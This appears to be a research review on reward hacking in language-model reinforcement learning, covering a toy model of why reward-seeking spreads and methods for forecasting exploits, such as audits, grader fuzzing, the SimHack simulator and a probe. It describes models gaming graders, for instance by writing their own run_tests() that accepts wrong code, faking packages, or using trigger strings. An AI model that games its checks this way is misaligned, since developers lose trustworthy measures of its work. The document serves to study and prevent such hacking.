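Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework with a similar purpose called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find out which ones promote misaligned traits. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

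An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or relies on a local skill, such as a trick that works in one environment. As in many models of evolution, the approach that currently earns more reward becomes more common. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach the same score. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become more common than the local skill because it starts out better or improves faster. If the local skill catches up soon enough, reward-seeking has no further advantage.

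With many environments, the outcome also depends on how much practice in one environment helps in the others. Suppose that such practice is worth half as much elsewhere for reward-seeking and only a twentieth as much for local skills. If developers divide a fixed number of attempts equally among N environments, and t is the share of the benefit that carries over, then the useful practice for each environment, as a fraction of the total, is

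(1 + (N − 1) × t) / N.

| Environments | Useful practice for reward-seeking (t = 0.5) | Useful practice for local skills (t = 0.05) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 55% | 14.5% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 6.0% | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 50.1% | 5.1% | 9.8 |

Adding environments leaves less practice for each local trick, while about half of all practice with the general strategy remains useful everywhere. The advantage here cannot exceed a factor of ten, the ratio of the two values of t.

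*Physics of RL* finds that training on enough different environments can make reward-seeking become dominant even if it is rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the number of environments required by a roughly constant factor. This held in simulations where some environments were more alike than others, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred between environments at least as well as local skills. In a real training run, the model would also have to try reward-seeking at least occasionally.

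The toy model assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve a reward-seeker's performance. In practice, a model that knows exactly what a grader rewards still needs the skill to write the program. One commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that reward-seeking might then not be worth learning, because further practice at the task itself could increase reward more. The post's author considered a different variation, in which local skills also help reward-seekers, and expected this to make reward-seeking win more easily.

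A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over to many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same must be true of working out what a user wants and doing it. Training in varied environments therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, but the argument doesn't let us predict which general strategy training will produce.

In the earlier experiments with coins and shields, more varied training could expose a bad rule because the rule eventually failed to earn reward. This doesn't work for reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker scores as well as a model that wants what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Where the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeker can score higher.

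## Forecasting exploitation before a training run

Developers can measure a lot about a particular exploit before training starts, even though nobody can count a model's possible goals. They can list the exploits an environment allows, test which ones the grader accepts, count how often the starting policy produces them, estimate the frequency of those too rare to count, and simulate the run. The list matters most because every later measurement covers only the exploits on it.

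### Listing the exploits

The usual way to build a list of exploits is to ask language models to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. The models could not see the grader's code, but they succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). One task had separate exploits that used fake packages, fake processes and fake programs, so fixing one would have left the others.

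The number of exploits an audit finds depends on the attacker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared every passing patch with the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Those runs found 28, 29 and 28 such tasks, but 35 different tasks in total, so each run missed at least six. Some of the differences may be harmless, since only 21.8% of tasks accepted a patch that differed on an input the issue described.

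Repeating the search for exploits can uncover ones that earlier searches missed. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi used a "hack agent" to look for exploits in the environments for its MiMo models. After each round of repairs, the developers ran the agent again, and it repeatedly found more exploits until it could find none in any environment. They also kept auditing during training, since a changing policy can find exploits that the agent missed. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean up to 500 per step. The grader gave confirmed exploits a reward of zero, so the figure doesn't show how far they would have spread without intervention.

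A list of exploits can also include some that training hardly ever finds. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a hint in the problem description. EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, but the models learned to exploit the graders very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

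In a fine-tuning experiment, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of unfamiliar exploits when asked to. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in less than 5%. Telling a model to cheat therefore shows whether it can find exploits, but developers have to test it with ordinary training prompts to learn how often it tends to use them.

### Measuring what the grader accepts

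*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested graders by fuzzing, a way of finding software faults by feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs. Ray paired deliberately faulty graders with stricter ones and gave both the same wrong answers, such as a response that mentions the right number but ends with a different one. The faulty mathematics grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers (83%), and the strict one accepted none. Most of the improvement came from requiring a clearly marked final answer, which cut the number accepted to 28.

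Finding no accepted wrong answers in such a test tells us only about the cases the fuzzer generated, and it can mislead even for those. Ray also tested jsonschema, an existing tool that checks whether structured data has the right format. It accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but only because it could not read any of them, so it might still have accepted a wrong answer in a format it could read.

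The exact wording of an exploit matters too. Lyu and colleagues, who introduced exposure, grouped exploits into 14 types and found that a judge's acceptance rate for one phrase differed from its average for that type by up to 67 percentage points. They therefore measured acceptance rates for the particular phrases their policies had learned, which gave somewhat better predictions than averages for whole types.

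An accepted exploit must also score higher than the policy's other responses for training to reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes arithmetic experiments in which a trigger made the grader accept wrong answers. When the trigger was "python", training reduced the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. The damage increased with this advantage multiplied by how often the policy used the trigger at the start of training.

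### Sampling the starting policy

Lyu and colleagues measured propensity by counting exploits in samples of 4,000 responses, 16 for each of 250 problems. Every exploit that took over in their main runs had an exposure high enough to produce at least 30 accepted examples in a sample of this size.

Finding no exploits in a sample rules out, at 95% confidence, only exploit rates above about 3 divided by the number of responses. If an exploit has probability p, then 4,000 independent responses contain none of it with probability (1 − p)^4000. This falls to 5% when p is 0.075%, so zero exploits in 4,000 responses rules out only rates above 0.075%. At that rate, one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs, with 76,800 responses, would contain about 58 exploits even without any reinforcement.

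| Responses sampled without finding the exploit | Highest rate still plausible | Expected exploits in 76,800 responses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | about 570 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 58 |
| 40,000 | 0.0075% | 6 |
| 230,000 | 0.0013% | 1 |

To be confident that a run will contain fewer than one exploit on average, developers would have to sample about three times as many responses as the run itself generates, which is impractical for a large run. At MiMo's 25,000 attempts per step, an exploit rate of 0.075% would produce about 19 exploits per step.

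A sample of 4,000 was still large enough for Lyu and colleagues' purpose. With 256 responses per step, a rate of 0.075% gives an exposure of at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any exploit took over in their main runs. But those runs lasted only 300 steps. If their fitted relationship between exposure and onset held at such low exposures, an exploit with an exposure of 0.19 would take over at around step 1,500. A longer run may therefore need a larger sample.

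The calculation also assumes the responses are independent. If an exploit occurs only on certain problems, 16 responses to one problem are less informative than one response to each of 16 problems. Even if none of 250 sampled problems is affected, about 1.2% of all problems could still be.

When an exploit is a fixed string, such as a lone brace, developers can avoid this problem because a language model assigns every string a probability, which they can read directly however small it is. When Lyu and colleagues tried this instead of counting, exposure predicted which exploits would take over about as well as before. But most exploits in programming tasks can take countless forms, and no one can add up all their probabilities.

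### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

Importance sampling makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the increase. Suppose a model begins its reasoning with a certain phrase once in a million responses, and the phrase often leads to an exploit. Researchers can use a second model that writes the phrase once in 100 responses, then let the first model continue from there. Because the second model makes the phrase 10,000 times as common, each exploit found this way counts as one ten-thousandth.

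In 2026, EleutherAI tested this method on GPT-OSS-20b. The second model was a copy that the researchers had fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning. When this copy reasoned about a problem, it often wrote natural-sounding text that led towards an exploit. The researchers gave the original model the first few words of this text to continue.

They then fine-tuned the original model on a different set of exploits and compared the estimates with direct counts during training. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 exploits in a billion responses, while the direct count was about 3 in 10,000. Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They became reasonably accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and even then the estimated rate sometimes exceeded 100%.

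The early estimates were too low because the borrowed openings began with thoughts about cheating, while most early exploits arose without them. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits found followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, and the model seemed to have written bad code by accident. By checkpoint 44, only a sixth of the exploits followed such reasoning. An estimate based on deliberate cheating can therefore miss the accidents from which the model might first learn an exploit during training.

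The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of responses. By the second cutoff, about 14 steps into training, the slopes perfectly separated the types that emerged from those that did not (a score of 1.00). Openings written by an unrelated language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.52, about as well as guessing.

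EleutherAI calls this test too easy. Of the 16 cases, the six in which an exploit emerged all came from the model trained on exploits. Of the ten in which none emerged, eight came from a control model trained on ordinary data and only two from the exploit-trained model, so the method mostly had to tell the two models apart. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, whereas a real forecast would have to tell which exploits will emerge within a single reinforcement-learning run. The method also needs several checkpoints, so it cannot give a forecast before training begins.

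Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the prompts most likely to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure the probability p of the behaviour for each prompt in a small test set and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts one would expect to try before finding a score that high. Extending the line predicts how likely the behaviour is on the worst prompt in a much larger set.

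Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically causes the behaviour with probability 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Expected probability on the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
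| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A prompt of the last kind could matter a great deal for an exploit. If GRPO sampled groups of eight responses to it, about one group in eight would contain the exploit, even though the exploit might be far too rare overall to appear in an ordinary sample.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test set, because only the top ten determine the line.

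The method also assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that the model stays fixed, but training changes the model from the first update. At best, developers could use the extrapolation to estimate how likely the starting policy is to produce an exploit somewhere in a large set of tasks, but not to predict how training will then affect the policy's use of that exploit.

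### Simulating the run

SimHack, which Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, does try to predict the course of training. It ignores the network's weights and tracks only how the policy behaves on each training prompt. This behavioural state consists of three probabilities per prompt: that a response is correct, that it hacks the reward, and that it does neither. A simulation works as follows:

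1. Sample the real starting policy to estimate the three probabilities for every prompt.
2. Choose the next batch of prompts according to the training recipe, and draw simulated responses from their probabilities.
3. Calculate how much better or worse each response scored than the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Use these results to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the batch.
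5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run.

The update rule is

new state ∝ α × old state + β.

The symbol ∝ means that the simulator rescales the three probabilities to add up to one. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. β adds a push that does not depend on those tendencies, so it can start hacking on a prompt where hacking was very rare. Both α and β depend on the responses in the latest batch.

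In practice, SimHack applies the rule to the logarithm of the odds. Let Δ be the amount by which training has so far raised the log-odds of hacking on a prompt. Ignoring a smoothing term, the next value is

(1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb,

where η follows the recipe's learning rate and A and b are the counterparts of α and β. Suppose η = 1, A = 0.05 and b = 0.1. A prompt that training has not yet affected moves from Δ = 0 to 0.1, which raises the odds of hacking by about 11%. A prompt already at Δ = 2 moves to 2.2, which raises them by about 22%.

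The simulator also has to learn how success on one prompt changes behaviour on others. A full table of these effects for 992 prompts and two behaviours would have almost four million entries. SimHack instead gives each combination of prompt and behaviour a few numbers that describe its influence on others and a few that describe how others influence it. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to the behaviour recorded at each step of earlier reference runs.

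### How well the simulation worked

The 992 prompts were programming problems. In each, the model was told that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its code but was not shown the function. It could write its own version that accepted wrong answers and earn the same reward as for a correct solution. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

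They fitted SimHack to ten runs of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that all used the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the larger Qwen3-4B by simulating each recipe 100 times. The recipes differed in the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate.

To check the predictions, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. For comparison, they also used five of the ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five. Over repeated splits, this method had an average error of 23.5%, compared with 11.3% for SimHack.

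| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 responses per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 responses per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |

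A simulation can beat real runs here because onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is unreliable, while the median of 100 simulations is steadier. The zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking never reached 50%, because Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that row, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%, so SimHack's advantage remains.

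SimHack's advantage over the five real runs nearly disappears for early onsets. A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over needs to know how early onset can come, as well as when it typically comes, so Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached onset. On an error measure that penalises late predictions more than early ones, SimHack scored 7.9% and the five real runs scored 8.3%. The real runs did better on three of the eight recipes.

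SimHack takes little compute once it has been set up. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model, and the simulations used almost no compute. But estimating the starting probabilities required 1,024 responses to each of the 992 prompts, or about a million in total. A typical run of the larger model generated only about 50,000 responses, although it also had to train on them.

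Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose between curricula, which are different orders for presenting the same prompts. They selected four promising designs from the simulations and trained real models with them. On average, the onset of exploitation came 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the models wrote 4.7% more correct solutions before onset, in relative terms. The exploit was still present in the environment.

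Among the standard prompt orders, starting with easy prompts led to a relatively early onset of hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts for the end, when few correct responses compete with the hacks.

SimHack cannot forecast an exploit that nobody has identified. Its reference runs must use the same pool of prompts as the planned run, and someone must be able to label the hacks in those runs. The small model also has to use the exploit often enough for the simulator to learn how it spreads, which won't happen if only a larger model is capable of it. The main test used two sizes of one model family and one kind of loophole, so it is unclear how well the learned effects carry over to other models and environments.

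### Comparing exploits and comparing recipes

Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate does not determine onset. A policy that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than one that hacked less, and the same policy could have very different onsets under different training recipes. This seems to conflict with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who successfully predicted the first exploit from exposure, which depends on the initial rate.

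Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run, where all exploits share the same learning rate, prompts and number of responses. These conditions affect when exploitation starts much more than which exploit comes first. Deng and colleagues instead compared whole runs, whose conditions differed.

Suppose an exploit takes over after earning a fixed number of rewards, 500 under one recipe and 2,000 under another with a lower learning rate. For simplicity, assume the exploit earns rewards at a constant rate until then.

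| Exposure | Onset under the first recipe | Onset under the second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | step 100 | step 400 |
| 2 | step 250 | step 1,000 |

Within each recipe, the exploit with the higher exposure takes over first. But an exploit with an exposure of 2 under the first recipe takes over before one with an exposure of 5 under the second.

Lyu and colleagues' own results show the same limit. They tested how well the highest exposure in a run predicted whether any exploit would take over. The separation score was 0.981 among the 21 runs on hard problems that began with added exploits. It fell to 0.865 when they included the 12 runs on easy problems, because some high-exposure exploits never spread on easy problems.

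The initial hacking rate also differs from exposure. Deng and colleagues' labels count failed attempts to hack as well as successful ones, so the rate does not fully account for whether the grader accepts a hack. The rate also leaves out the number of responses per step, which exposure includes. Raising that number led to earlier onsets in their experiments, as exposure would predict.

Developers can use exposure to decide which known exploit to fix first. To choose between training recipes, they also need to know how quickly rewards change behaviour under each one, which SimHack estimates from earlier runs.

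### A warning during training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for signs that a policy has learned how to fool its grader before it does so often. They trained language models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that allowed three kinds of exploit. At intervals, they showed the model the same wrong programs, all of which passed these tests. For each one, they asked whether the program solves the task, whether the tests will accept it, and how a program could pass the tests without solving the task.

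Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of the wrong programs for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. A high score means the model can usually identify a program as wrong, predict that it will pass and explain why.

In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking began about 40 steps later, at about step 164, when hacks made up at least 25% of responses in two consecutive evaluations. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report that nearby values gave the same order of events. A developer would have to fix the threshold before the run to use it as an alarm.

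The probe also provided information that the current hacking rate did not. Checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5% but a high probe score had an average hacking rate of 37% 20 steps later. Those that hacked in 15% to 30% of responses but had a low probe score averaged 25% after the same number of steps.

These forecasts come from checkpoints of a run already under way. A model that had learned nothing about the exploits scored around 0.15, and at that level sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away. A low score before training therefore does little to rule out hacking in a run of several hundred steps. The probe also needs examples of the exploits, so it shares the main weakness of the earlier methods.

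The probe may be more informative when a new run starts from a model that has already had reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues continued training a model that was hacking in 40% of responses, this time with a complete set of tests. The hacking rate fell to 3%, but the probe score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the faulty tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. It probably returned faster partly because the model was still hacking in 3% of responses, whereas the original model had to discover the exploits first. Even so, the probe showed a difference between the two models that a low hacking rate could easily have hidden.
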